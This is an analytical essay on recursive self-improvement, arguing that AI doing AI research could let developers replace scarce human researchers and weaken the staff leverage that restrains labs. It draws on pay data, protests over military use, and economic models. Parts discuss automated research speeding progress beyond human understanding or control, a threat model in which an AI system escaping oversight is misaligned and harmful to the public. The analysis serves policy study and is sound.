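# Recursive self-improvement as a substitute for human AI researchers, and what it means for competition between labs

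## What does it mean to replace AI researchers with compute?

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do more of that research. In the strict sense of the term, the process needs no humans. The companies closest to it are frontier developers, or labs, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. They compete for customers, chips and the fairly small number of people who know how to build such models. Those people can turn down a project, resign, or speak out about their employer. If AI systems took over the research, a developer could use computing power for much of the work it now has to recruit people to do, and it would depend less on its researchers' consent.

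### How developers make a frontier model

A large AI model is a very long list of numbers called parameters. A training program adjusts them little by little, first until the model predicts text well and then until it carries out tasks well. For a frontier model, this takes a data centre full of specialised chips. Staff decide what the program should do, which data to feed it and how to spread the job over the chips, rather than writing the model's abilities in by hand. They learn which of these decisions work by trying them.

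Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, June 2026) divides this work into engineering and research. Engineers write the code, set up the infrastructure and oversee the training. Researchers decide which experiments to run, interpret the results and choose which ideas to try next. The boundary is loose in practice. In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, the policy writer Dean Ball (2026) points out that OpenAI gives everyone the title "Member of the Technical Staff" for this reason. Both kinds of work count as research labour, meaning the thinking, coding and judgement that go into AI research, whether people or AI systems supply them.

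Ball describes AI research as mostly a grinding pursuit of small gains, with the search for entirely new approaches as a smaller part. For example, a researcher might suspect that a model would learn faster if the training data came in a different order. She writes the code, trains a few small models each way and compares them. Often she finds no difference, or a gain that disappears in a larger model, and she moves on.

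Economists of AI call the combined effect of these gains algorithmic efficiency. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the inverse of the computing power needed to train a model to a given level. By its figures, the computing power needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Researchers and chips are therefore already partial substitutes, because an idea that halves the computing power needed to train a model is worth about as much, for that purpose, as twice the chips.

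Compute means computing power, measured in chips, chip-hours or arithmetic operations. AI developers use it in three ways. Training compute goes into the final training of a model that the company will release. Experimental compute goes into testing ideas beforehand, such as different orderings of the training data. Inference compute goes into running a model that already exists. A chatbot uses inference compute to answer a customer, and an AI agent (a model that works through a task with little supervision) uses it to write the code for a lab's next experiment.

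Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Josh You, of the research group Epoch AI, that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs, the part outsiders hear about, and 90% went to experiments. Estimates for Chinese developers are similar. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on the inference compute that labs spend on research. That gap matters because this is the compute that would replace researchers. Human and AI researchers both use up experimental compute. The paper also cites an estimate that researchers' salaries make up around a third of the cost of training a model.

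### Where the term comes from

The British mathematician I. J. Good described recursive self-improvement before the term existed. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that could far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine "could design even better machines", and Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow.

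Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, popularized the phrase "recursive self-improvement" and may have coined it. In *Recursive Self-Improvement*, Yudkowsky (2008) considered what happens when a process that is good at improving other processes is applied to itself. He expected it either to flatline or to take off very fast ("FOOM"), and thought progress at anything like a human pace extremely unlikely. He pictured a single AI rewriting its own code. If it found a better algorithm for storing memories, for example, it could install that algorithm in itself.

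The term "recursive self-improvement" is now used more to describe how a company works. A model writes code and runs experiments to produce a separate successor model, which then takes over the job. Anthropic reserves the term for a system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and said in June 2026 that it had not reached that point and might never do so. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) reports that OpenAI had already used the phrase in a December 2025 blog post, but *RSI Is the New AGI* recounts that Anthropic's piece made it common on social media. With this shift in meaning, recursive self-improvement became partly a question of who or what does the research staff's work.

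Cunningham and colleagues found the term so inconsistent that they mostly replaced it with narrower ones, such as "R&D automatability". They call research automatable when AI can autonomously make improvements at least equivalent to those of human researchers, at equal cost. A company might still not have automated research that meets this definition, because new tools spread slowly through an organisation or because the law requires it to keep its people.

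The balance of power between a developer and its staff may depend on automatability. A researcher's threat to resign loses force once her employer could replace her with AI next month for the same money, even if she is still doing the work. Equal cost may also be a stricter condition than necessary here, because a developer that badly wanted to do something its staff opposed could decide to pay more for AI labour than it had paid for theirs.

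### The argument, step by step

1. Skilled AI researchers are scarce. Ball takes it as known that talent limits the labs, since they offer top people packages worth tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, an article from 2025, Tom Davidson of the non-profit Forethought Research puts the number of top researchers behind the biggest innovations at perhaps "double digits".

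2. Developers depend on these researchers, and the dependence gives the researchers influence, or staff leverage: losing them would slow the work, so management has a reason to listen. Some staff also address governments directly. In July 2026, as Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) report in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination.

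3. AI systems can do the researchers' work. Ball asks readers to assume that substantial automation is near. Anthropic finds full automation plausible, but sees people as still ahead in research taste, the skill of choosing which questions and experiments are worth pursuing.

4. A developer can buy AI research labour as compute. Once a model can do the work, getting more of it means running more copies. One open-ended safety project that Anthropic published in April 2026 took its AI agents 800 cumulative hours and roughly $18,000 of compute, which is a little over $22 an hour. Humans had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric.

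5. Compute and access to a capable model therefore take the place of recruitment. This is the step that Transformer states most directly: companies might no longer have to compete for human researchers, because they could run millions of artificial ones in parallel. Ball forecasts that the effective "workforces" of the frontier labs will grow within a year or two from thousands to tens of thousands, and then to hundreds of thousands, nearly all of them AI.

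6. A developer can therefore proceed without the people who would refuse.

No single text sets out all six steps. Transformer's article and Ball's essay get as far as the replacement of recruitment, then Transformer turns mainly to the dangers of speed and Ball to how fast progress might become. The last step draws on a more general argument about labour and capital from the essay *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most human intellectual work). The essay argues that when AI replaces labour across a society, people become less important relative to the other things that production requires, including money and data centres, and this weakens the incentive to care about people. The same reasoning applies to the staff of a single company, because a walkout is a serious threat only if the employer cannot replace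 the people who walk out.

Some of these inferences are stronger than others. The step from AI that can do the work to AI labour for sale is nearly automatic for a company that owns the model, because software is easy to copy, but it is less so for everyone else. A developer behind the frontier may have to rent a model from a competitor, who can cut it off, or use an open-weight model, one whose parameters are public so that anyone with enough compute can run and modify it. The inference to the last step is weak for a different reason, because people other than researchers can also stop a project. The argument also describes only what a developer could do, and gives no reason to think that any particular company wants to do something its researchers would refuse.

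### Help, replacement and runaway acceleration

Discussions of AI doing AI research often conflate three claims: that AI helps researchers, that it replaces them, and that AI progress then accelerates without limit. Specialists disagree about how far each leads to the next. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes an expert workshop in July 2025 at which the views discussed ranged from full automation being on its way to AI being a mundane extension of the software tools researchers have always used.

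AI that only helps researchers does not replace them, and it could even make them harder to replace. A researcher who directs fifty AI agents produces more than she did alone, so the company loses more if she leaves. As long as the agents need her, better agents may increase her bargaining power.

Replacement differs from acceleration and does not require it. Suppose a lab has 1,000 research staff, the size Ball uses for illustration, and AI systems can do exactly what those people do, at the same speed and for the same money. AI progress would not speed up, but the lab could lose all 1,000 people and keep its competitive position, which is all the argument requires.

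Acceleration depends on a further quantity, and Cunningham and colleagues give a condition for it. Hold fixed everything that comes from outside, such as the number of people and chips, and raise algorithmic efficiency by 1%. This changes the pace of further improvement in two ways. There is a direct effect of *a* per cent, since earlier discoveries can make the next one easier or harder. There is also an effect through better AI: the extra efficiency makes AI systems *c* per cent more capable, and each 1% of capability raises the pace of improvement by *b* per cent. Progress accelerates on its own if

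*a* + (*b* × *c*) > 1.

If the sum is below 1, growth gradually fades, and if it is exactly 1, growth is steadily exponential. Full automation does not guarantee a sum above 1, because good ideas may become harder to find faster than AI becomes better at finding them. I. J. Good therefore went too far in saying that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

The paper's rough calibration, from September 2026, put recursive self-improvement below the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. It measured capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. Under the paper's assumptions, crossing the threshold requires each additional point to raise research productivity by about 15%. Anthropic's engineers had reported a fourfold gain from using AI, and the models in the comparison were 16 points apart, which works out at about 9%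 a point. The paper describes the fourfold figure as very likely too high. It also says that the return per point has probably been rising, and does not rule out crossing the threshold soon.

A sum below 1 would not stop research, because the outside inputs keep growing. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. Yudkowsky's choice between flatlining and taking off applies to a closed loop, but a company that keeps buying chips is adding inputs from outside. Such a company could replace its researchers with AI and still advance at an ordinary pace, set largely by how fast its compute grows.

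Ball's numbers allow for the same outcome. If human researchers produce efficiency gains of 400% a year, Ball thinks it unlikely that ten times as many researchers, most of them automated, would produce 4,000%. The figure might be 800%, or only 480%. Ege Erdil, co-founder of a company that builds training data for automating software engineering, told Transformer that automating research effort would be useful but would not by itself drive enormous progress. Both views are consistent with every step of the argument about staff.

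Fist and colleagues also distinguish full automation from the resulting acceleration, and they find empirical support for rapid progress towards full automation.

Cases between helping researchers and replacing them are harder to classify. Anthropic thinks the most likely near future is one in which AI does most of the development while humans still set directions and judge results, so that a company of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or more. AI would then replace thousands of researchers the company would otherwise have needed to hire. But the 100 people would be harder to replace than ever, and if even a few of them refused to cooperate, they could delay a great deal of work.

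## How does the need for scarce researchers restrain AI developers?

Researchers have more influence over a developer the harder they are to replace. In Brookings' *Researchers United?*, a commentary from early 2025, a venture capitalist who invests in AI attributes their power to supply and demand. At a company like Airbnb or Snap, thousands of people outside the firm could do most of the jobs. But an AI technologist once told the investor that maybe 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. The investor adds that this number has since grown, but that very few people can improve on the best models.

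Few researchers have experience with the largest training runs, because only a few companies have enough chips for them. In 华尔街见闻's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, a Chinese news feature on AI hiring, a headhunter estimates that about 200 people in China could lead large-scale pretraining, the long first stage of training a model. Researchers there call the knowledge these people have the "recipe". It includes the size of the model, the mix of data and a collection of tricks, and people learn it largely by trial and error. A company can get the recipe by hiring someone who knows it. One full experiment on a large model can cost tens of millions of yuan in compute, so a researcher who prevents a single mistake may save the company several times her pay.

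### Pay and hiring since 2025

When Meta was assembling its new Superintelligence Labs group in July 2025, news reports claimed that it had offered leading researchers signing bonuses of up to $100 million. In *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里*, the Chinese commentator 宁 (2026) compares different accounts from the people involved. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, confirmed that Meta was making offers. Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the offers were real, and cheap compared with the value a company gets in return. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, denied that anyone had received $100 million for signing and said the figure combined different kinds of pay. In *硅谷砸钱、中国跨界，AI 人才战打到具身智能*, 钟 (2026) cites press reports of packages worth up to $300 million over four years, but warns that some of these numbers are inflated. The nine-figure offers were probably totals over several years, and very few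 people can have received them.

Company accounts are a better guide to what less famous staff earn. In 2025 OpenAI's British subsidiary paid its 110 employees £87 million in salaries and £168 million in shares, according to IT之家's *OpenAI伦敦分部去年人均薪酬超230万英镑，堪比英超球星* (2026), which relays a Guardian report. That is about £2.3 million each, up from £1.1 million the year before. The average includes sales and government-affairs staff, and researchers earn the most. An ordinary algorithm researcher in the 华尔街见闻 feature says that the annual pay such researchers in China would accept doubled within a year, from over 1 million yuan to over 2 million (roughly $300,000).

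Anthropic had 5,300 employees when it went public in November 2026. *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why* (Fore, 2026) reports that the average employee's stake was worth more than $40 million at the initial share price, and that an estimated 598 employees, not counting the founders, held over $100 million each. These figures mostly reflect how much the company's value rose after people joined, so they do not measure what Anthropic would pay a new recruit.

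Well-known researchers kept changing jobs through 2026. In June, Noam Shazeer, who co-led Google's Gemini models, left for OpenAI, and in the same week John Jumper, known for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, left for Anthropic (Southern, 2026, *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic*). In August, Jeff Dean, who had been at Google since 1999, left to found a start-up with several other top researchers (The Week, 2026, *Google*). The same month, Luke Metz joined Meta, though he had returned to OpenAI only earlier that year (Fried, 2026, *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*). By 宁's figures, Meta hired 778 research scientists in one year and lost 785, while Anthropic's research staff grew by about 150%.

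Leading researchers were still expensive in late 2026, even though AI systems were doing more of the labs' work. One possible reason is that a researcher with good AI tools is worth more to her employer. Another is that the companies had far more money, much of it in their own rising shares.

Dependence on scarce researchers can restrain a developer when it recruits, tries to retain staff, assigns work, or wants to keep something private.

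### Candidates choose between employers

The most detailed account of recruitment as a restraint comes from *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026). Amodei writes that many of the thousands of people Anthropic has recruited came because of some responsible practice, X. When such a candidate accepts, he asks her to tell the companies she turned down that X was the reason. Almost without fail, he writes, those companies become much more interested in X once a few candidates have said this. Fore quotes him saying more bluntly at a 2024 conference that "after that's happened five times, the other company gets really sick of it". Before long, Amodei said then, the other company has a team doing the same thing. He calls the wider strategy a "Race to the Top".

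If a candidate declines an offer without saying why, the company has to guess, and might conclude that it should have offered more money. Suppose instead that a developer makes offers to ten researchers it badly wants, and three decline, explaining that it lacks an independent team to test its models for dangerous abilities. Setting up that team is now worth roughly as much to the developer as hiring those three researchers. If the team costs less than that, the developer has a business reason to set it up, so this pressure could work even on a company with no scruples about safety.

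This mechanism has limits, because candidates can only reward what they can see from outside. It should therefore favour visible and fairly cheap practices, such as publishing a policy, over expensive and invisible ones, such as quietly holding back a product. Amodei also says that it works best for the leading company, but to some extent for others. It also depends on candidates agreeing about what counts as responsible. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, says that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely to cause a catastrophe.

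Amodei's testimony also comes from an interested party. Some outside evidence indicates that Anthropic competes well for staff. 钟 cites a February 2026 report by the data company SignalFire, which found that OpenAI engineers were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as Anthropic engineers were to leave for OpenAI. But the engineers who joined Anthropic may have moved for its shares.

In an older case, the founders of the London lab DeepMind secured a promise that did not last. When they sold the lab to Google in 2014, they turned down a Facebook offer that would have paid them twice as much. The journalist Lovely recounts in *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak* that Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had refused a clause giving an independent ethics board oversight of the technology. Google accepted such a clause, along with a ban on military use. The ethics board met once,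 in 2015. In early 2025, Google dropped the part of its AI policy that ruled out applications likely to cause harm.

### Staff threaten to leave

Researchers' threats to quit are strongest when they make them together. A single resignation is usually a nuisance to a large lab, but if a whole team leaves, the lab loses months of work and a competitor may gain its methods.

In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, most of the employees threatened to leave, and within days he was chief executive again. Brookings gives this as an example of the power of AI staff, and it is a clear one. But staff can use that power to protect a chief executive or a share price as readily as to protect the public. OpenAI's employees used it to reverse a decision by the board, which was responsible for overseeing the chief executive. Many of them also stood to lose money if the company fell apart,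 because OpenAI pays its staff partly in equity.

Seven OpenAI employees left and founded Anthropic in 2021. Several former employees told Nolan that the seven left mainly because they thought OpenAI's leadership was not taking safety seriously enough, although personal conflicts also played a part. OpenAI kept developing AI after they left. Anthropic gave researchers with similar worries a more meaningful choice of employer, but it also added another company to the race.

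Researchers can often influence a company without explicitly threatening to leave. In *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026), an OpenAI investor says the heads of AI companies must prioritise safety and embrace regulation if they want to keep their best researchers. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. Employees also say they helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. The company went on to back a transparency bill in Illinois and, very late in the process, a bill on independent audits in California.

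It is hard to tell how much of this was due to the staff. An OpenAI spokesperson told Curi that the company's positions are ultimately driven by what it sees in its own technology. Executives were also reacting to a political backlash against AI and to safety incidents, and because some regulation seemed inevitable, they had reason to try to shape it. Still, one source close to the US administration complained that the researchers had "neutered" OpenAI on policy, which suggests they had some influence.

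### Staff refuse particular work

Employees who stay can still object to a project. In 2018 many Google employees opposed Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and in response Google let the contract lapse in 2019. But the programme continued because Palantir took the contract, and Lovely notes that the Pentagon later used Anthropic's AI in classified settings through Maven.

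The same issue returned in 2026, when the US Department of War (the renamed Department of Defense) pressed AI companies to loosen their limits on military use. Anthropic refused to let the department use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In an open letter titled "We Will Not Be Divided", employees of Google and OpenAI urged their own leaders to refuse the same two uses, as Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reports. The Decoder counted about 175 signatories from Google and nearly 50 from OpenAI early on, and TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits* later reported nearly a thousand. More than 100 of Google's AI staff wrote separately to Jeff Dean, then the company's chief scientist.

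Their employers signed deals with the Pentagon anyway. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI made its deal hours after Anthropic's negotiations collapsed, seemingly on terms that Anthropic had rejected. The government labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and employees of rival companies filed a court brief in Anthropic's support. More than 560 Google employees then asked their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse classified military work. They included over 20 directors, vice-presidents and senior researchers, according to ICT Business' *Google Employees Sign Letter Against Military AI Use*. The signatories warned that harmful uses could go on in classified projects without employees knowing. Google still made a deal that allows "any lawful use" of its AI in the Pentagon's classified work.

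The staff succeeded in 2018 but failed in 2026. One difference is that the government was pushing much harder in 2026 and had shown what it might do to a company that refused. It also had several suppliers to choose from. Lovely lists SpaceX, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon and others as parties to similar agreements. In addition, "We Will Not Be Divided" was an appeal to management, which is weaker than a credible threat to stop work. Anthropic held out, but its chief executive agreed with the objectors. Even so, Curi reports that researchers complicated Anthropic's later attempts to reach a settlement with the Pentagon, so staff may have made it harder for the company to give way.

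After these defeats, DeepMind's British employees voted to unionise, which Lovely describes as a first at a frontier AI company. They want Google to commit to not developing technology whose main purpose is to harm people, to set up an independent ethics body, and to give each worker a right to refuse projects on moral grounds. If Google says no, they are considering protests and "research strikes". Striking researchers would keep making small updates but try to avoid, without anyone noticing, work likely to greatly improve products like Gemini.

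That tactic suits research. Most ideas fail, so a manager who sees no progress for three months cannot easily tell bad luck from a deliberate lack of effort. Striking unnoticed would be much harder on a production line. However, no research strike had taken place when Lovely wrote, and open protest carries risks. In 2024, Google fired 50 employees who had protested against a contract with the Israeli government.

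### Staff tell outsiders

Researchers often learn about a problem before anyone outside the company does. They can tell journalists, regulators or the public, or resign and explain why. In September 2026 the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon quit and publicly attacked the company's safety practices, and several colleagues who still worked there endorsed his concerns. Nolan reports that on the day of the company's stock market debut in November, Coxon joined more than 100 protesters outside its San Francisco headquarters demanding a ban on recursive self-improvement. The flotation still went ahead. An OpenAI safety lead also resigned that October, saying that the company's culture had broken down.

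AI companies tolerate a good deal of this compared with other industries. Curi describes largely freewheeling policies that let researchers criticise competitors and debate the AI race on social media as a perk of the job. But on 1 October OpenAI fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. The company said they had broken the trust needed to keep its systems safe, while Curi took the firings as a sign that OpenAI will accept only so much dissent. Both may be right, because a lab has good reasons to guard its secrets, but the rules that protect them can also discourage people from reporting something the public ought to know.

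*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the July appeal to the US government, is the largest joint statement by AI staff. It had 1,134 signatories on its first day (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and later 1,171. They warn that automated AI research might speed up progress so much that no one can understand or control the resulting systems. They want the US government to support international work on ways to slow such research in case that is ever necessary, but they do not ask anyone to slow down yet.

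Amodei signed the statement, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and both Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed it, so it was not a revolt of employees against their bosses. The signatories also say that each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, which is a problem for the idea that staff can restrain a developer from within. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, added in a personal comment that no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally. If the signatories thought that pressure on their own employers was enough, they would have had less reason to appeal to the US government.

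By the end of September, the White House had agreed a voluntary accord with AI companies and taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting incidents. The statement may have helped, but safety incidents and the political backlash were also adding to the pressure for government action.

### Paying more to overcome a bad reputation

A developer that researchers dislike can offer them more money. Suppose a researcher has offers from two labs, A and B. She approves of how A behaves and would need at least *d* dollars a year extra to choose B. If A pays a salary of *w*, then B can hire her for anything above

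*w* + *d*.

The extra *d* is what economists call a compensating differential, a wage premium like those other employers pay for night shifts or dangerous work. Staff preferences thus make bad behaviour more expensive without prohibiting it. If B needs *n* such researchers, reforming saves it money only if reform costs less than *n* × *d* a year.

For a rich company, the price may be small. If B needs 1,000 researchers and each wants an extra $1 million a year, the premium comes to $1 billion a year. According to The Week, Google planned to spend $205 billion in 2026, and $1 billion is about 0.5% of that. The premium would be a much greater burden for a start-up without such resources.

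In the nearest real case, in 2017, DeepMind's founders tried to break away from Google because they were increasingly worried about what it would do with their inventions. Google raised the salaries and stock awards of the founders and their staff, and they stayed. This is what one would expect if the wage-premium objection is right, but it does not prove that money changed their minds, because it is difficult to leave a parent company that owns your work, regardless of pay.

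The premium can also be larger than *d* suggests. B cannot tell how much each candidate minds, so it may have to pay everyone what the more reluctant ones require, and its existing staff will probably ask for the same. Some people will refuse any salary. If only 100 people have the skill a lab needs and 60 of them refuse to work there, it has to compete with every other lab for the remaining 40. Moral objections therefore cost an employer much more when researchers are scarce than they would in an ordinary job market. If AI could do the work of the missing 60, the premium would shrink or disappear.

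The people who accept a lab's premium are, on average, those who mind its behaviour least, so the lab may hear fewer objections later. Even a company that wants idealistic staff has trouble keeping money from influencing who joins. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that Amodei has questioned whether newer employees are joining Anthropic for the right reasons. Anthropic does not negotiate pay offers, and one candidate recalled an interviewer asking how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock went to zero. But candidates can prepare for such questions, and some spend thousands of dollars on coaching and mock interviews.

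An employee with $40 million can afford to resign on principle, but she has a reason to stay quiet if that money is in her employer's shares. The shares give employees little formal control. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in order to sell shares to the public, describes a special class of stock for employees that votes only on certain limited matters. The founders' special class carries 50.1% of the votes on matters put to stockholders generally, and an independent trust elects most of the board. Any influence ordinary researchers have at Anthropic must therefore come mostly from the company's need for their work.

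### Capabilities researchers and safety researchers

Labs need some kinds of researcher more than others. Capabilities researchers make models better at tasks, and safety researchers study how to keep models under control and test them for dangerous behaviour. If a lab's best capabilities researchers quit, its next model is likely to be late or worse, whereas losing safety researchers may even speed up the release, because fewer people will be looking for reasons to delay it.

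People who write about AI safety disagree about how much leverage safety researchers have. Some think they have none of their own, and that labs fund their work chiefly to please the star capabilities researchers, many of whom care about safety. Others find this plainly false. They have a point, because a lab may need safety work to satisfy regulators or customers, and a safety researcher who resigns can tell regulators, customers and future job candidates what worried her. But much of her influence then depends on how other people react, while a leading capabilities researcher can hurt the company just by leaving.

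Safety researchers, then, probably get most of their leverage from their colleagues in capabilities research. Brookings observes that a single employee may not be able to stop the release of a model she considers too risky, since the company's leaders control the budget and others will replace those who resign. A safety team is in a stronger position if the capabilities researchers building the model threaten to leave too. AI would remove that threat if it replaced the capabilities researchers, but not if it replaced only the safety researchers.

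## When can compute do a researcher's work?

If half of a lab's researchers resigned, the damage would depend on how well AI could do their work. Economists describe such cases with a production function, a formula for how much a company produces from its inputs. Here the output is research labour, and the inputs are people and the inference compute that runs AI researchers. The formulas below hold experimental compute fixed.

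### Adding people and AI together

The simplest formula treats AI as extra staff:

*R* = *H* + *K* / *u*

Here *R* is the lab's effective research labour, counted in researchers, *H* is the number of human researchers, and *K* is the inference compute the lab uses for research. The compute needed for one researcher-equivalent, the amount of AI work that yields as much research as one human researcher, is *u*. Suppose a lab runs AI researchers on 10,000 chips, and it takes five chips to match one human researcher. The AI then does the work of 2,000 researchers. If the lab also employs 1,000 human researchers, *R* is 3,000.

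Under this formula, a lab can make up for losing any number of its researchers, even all of them, by adding five chips for each one who leaves.

Better models reduce *u*. Cunningham and colleagues include the quality of the model by writing AI labour as

*N* = *K* · *C*^γ

*N* is the number of researcher-equivalents (in suitable units), and *C* is the capability of the model. The exponent γ (gamma) measures the value of a better model relative to more copies of the same one. Raising *C* by 1% increases *N* as much as raising *K* by γ%. Each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index multiplies *C* by about 2.7, and γ is estimated at roughly 0.15 to 0.3. A one-point gain therefore yields 16% to 35% more researcher-equivalents from the same compute. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, which compounds to a gain of between 11-fold and 120-fold.

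That range is very wide, and it may not contain the right answer, because the estimate of γ combines two studies that used different tasks and different generations of models. I am more worried that both formulas assume enough quantity can always make up for a lack of quality.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses an example to show why it is hard to believe that research labour simply adds up. If it did, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. By the same logic, enough copies of a weak model could replace a strong researcher. Simple addition makes more sense for an AI system that can already do every part of a researcher's job, because each extra copy is then an extra researcher.

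### When some tasks still need people

Suppose AI can do some of the tasks in a research project and people have to do the rest. Economists often combine two such inputs with a Cobb–Douglas function:

*R* = *H*^α · *N*^(1−α)

The exponent α (alpha) is the share of tasks that still need people. If α is 1, AI contributes nothing, and if α is 0, people contribute nothing. In between, losing 1% of the people costs the lab about α% of its research labour, however much AI it has. (A full version of the formula also has a constant in front, which makes no difference to percentage changes.)

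The two formulas differ in their elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. It is infinite when the formula adds people and AI together, and 1 in the Cobb–Douglas case. When it is near 0, the lab needs both in fixed proportion, and the tasks that only people can do may limit how fast the whole lab works. For example, if a person has to approve each new training method and the staff can assess ten a month, the lab will adopt at most ten a month, even if its AI systems propose thousands. Doubling the AI would not raise that limit, but halving the staff would cut it to five.

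### Half the researchers resign

Suppose a lab has 1,000 researchers and AI that does the work of 2,000 more (the numbers are invented). Then 500 of the researchers leave, and nothing else changes.

| How people and AI combine | Research labour lost | Extra AI needed to make up the loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The lab has no AI | 50% | Not applicable |
| AI replaces people perfectly | 17% | 500 researcher-equivalents |
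| Cobb–Douglas, α = 0.5 | 29% | 2,000 researcher-equivalents |
| Cobb–Douglas, α = 0.1 | 7% | About 160 researcher-equivalents |
| Human-only tasks set the pace | 50% | No amount is enough |

With perfect replacement, halving the number of people reduces research labour from 3,000 to 2,500. In the Cobb–Douglas cases, it multiplies research labour by 0.5^α, which is about 0.71 when α is 0.5 and 0.93 when α is 0.1.

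The larger the loss, the more leverage the researchers have. The last column shows how much the lab would have to expand its AI workforce to make up the loss if it ignored them. When α is 0.5, it would have to double that workforce. When tasks that only humans can do limit the pace of progress, the researchers have as much leverage as they would in a lab with no AI, even though AI may be doing most of the work.

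The loss is smaller when a tenth of the tasks need people (7%) than when none do (17%) because the Cobb–Douglas formula keeps all 1,000 people on that tenth, which is more than the work requires. A sensible lab would move some of them to tasks that AI can also do. In Tadepalli's model, people and AI then add up as in the simplest formula, and the loss from the resignations is 17% again. The 7% figure therefore applies only to a lab that doesn't reassign its surplus people.

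Buying more compute before a dispute helps in only some of these cases. If AI replaces people perfectly and the lab has 20,000 researcher-equivalents instead of 2,000, losing 500 people reduces its research output by only about 2%. In the Cobb–Douglas case with α at 0.5, the loss is still 29%.

The example also treats all researchers as interchangeable. If the 500 who left included everyone able to lead a large training run, the lab would lose much more than the table shows.

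### Cheaper AI and more capable AI

Tadepalli's model, published in October 2026, separates two ways AI can improve. It divides AI research into many tasks, some of which only people can do. Either people or AI can do the rest, and their labour is added together. The tasks complement one another, with an elasticity of substitution between 0 and 1, so doing a lot of one cannot fully make up for neglecting another.

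Tadepalli calls AI more capable when it can do a larger share of the tasks, and more efficient when the same inference compute yields more work on tasks it could already do. Efficiency is roughly how cheap AI labour is, but it also includes quality. Tadepalli counts better code at the same cost as greater efficiency, on the assumption that doing a task better is interchangeable with doing it more cheaply.

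If α is again the share of tasks that need people (Tadepalli uses the letter for the opposite share), then even unlimited AI cannot raise research labour above

*H* / α^(1/(1−σ))

where σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Tadepalli sets it at 0.61, a value borrowed from a model of automation in the wider economy, because nobody has estimated it for AI research. With that value, a lab with 1,000 researchers and an α of 0.5 can never have more than about 5,900 researchers' worth of labour. If α falls to 0.1, the ceiling rises to about 366,000.

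In the same model, if α is 0.5 and the AI is worth 2,000 researchers, the resignation of 500 people reduces the lab's research labour by 37%. If AI becomes ten times cheaper, so that the lab can afford 20,000 researcher-equivalents, the loss rises to 46%, because the human-only tasks limit the work more and the people who do them become harder to spare. If AI instead becomes more capable and α falls to 0.1, the loss drops to 17%. With both improvements, it is about 12%. A developer that wants to depend less on its staff therefore needs AI that can do more of their tasks, since cheaper AI alone could make it more dependent on them.

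Tadepalli's own question is whether AI progress could keep accelerating with a fixed number of people and chips. This would require both kinds of improvement. Cheaper AI alone runs into the ceiling set by human-only tasks. More capable AI alone spreads the same compute over more tasks, and total research labour can never exceed *H* + *N*. For each kind, Tadepalli estimates a rate of return, and acceleration continues only if both returns are above 1:

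- The return for efficiency is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. The estimate is 1.07, from efficiency growth of about 2.5-fold a year and growth in lab staff of about 2.4-fold.
- The return for capability is the number of times the ceiling doubles when research effort doubles. The estimate is 3.45.

Both estimates are very uncertain. In 200,000 simulations with different assumptions, both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of cases, only the capability return did in 37%, only the efficiency return did in 7%, and neither did in 7%. Efficiency had the lower return in 80% of the simulations, so Tadepalli considers it the likely bottleneck for a runaway acceleration. For replacing staff, the main bottleneck is instead the share of human-only tasks.

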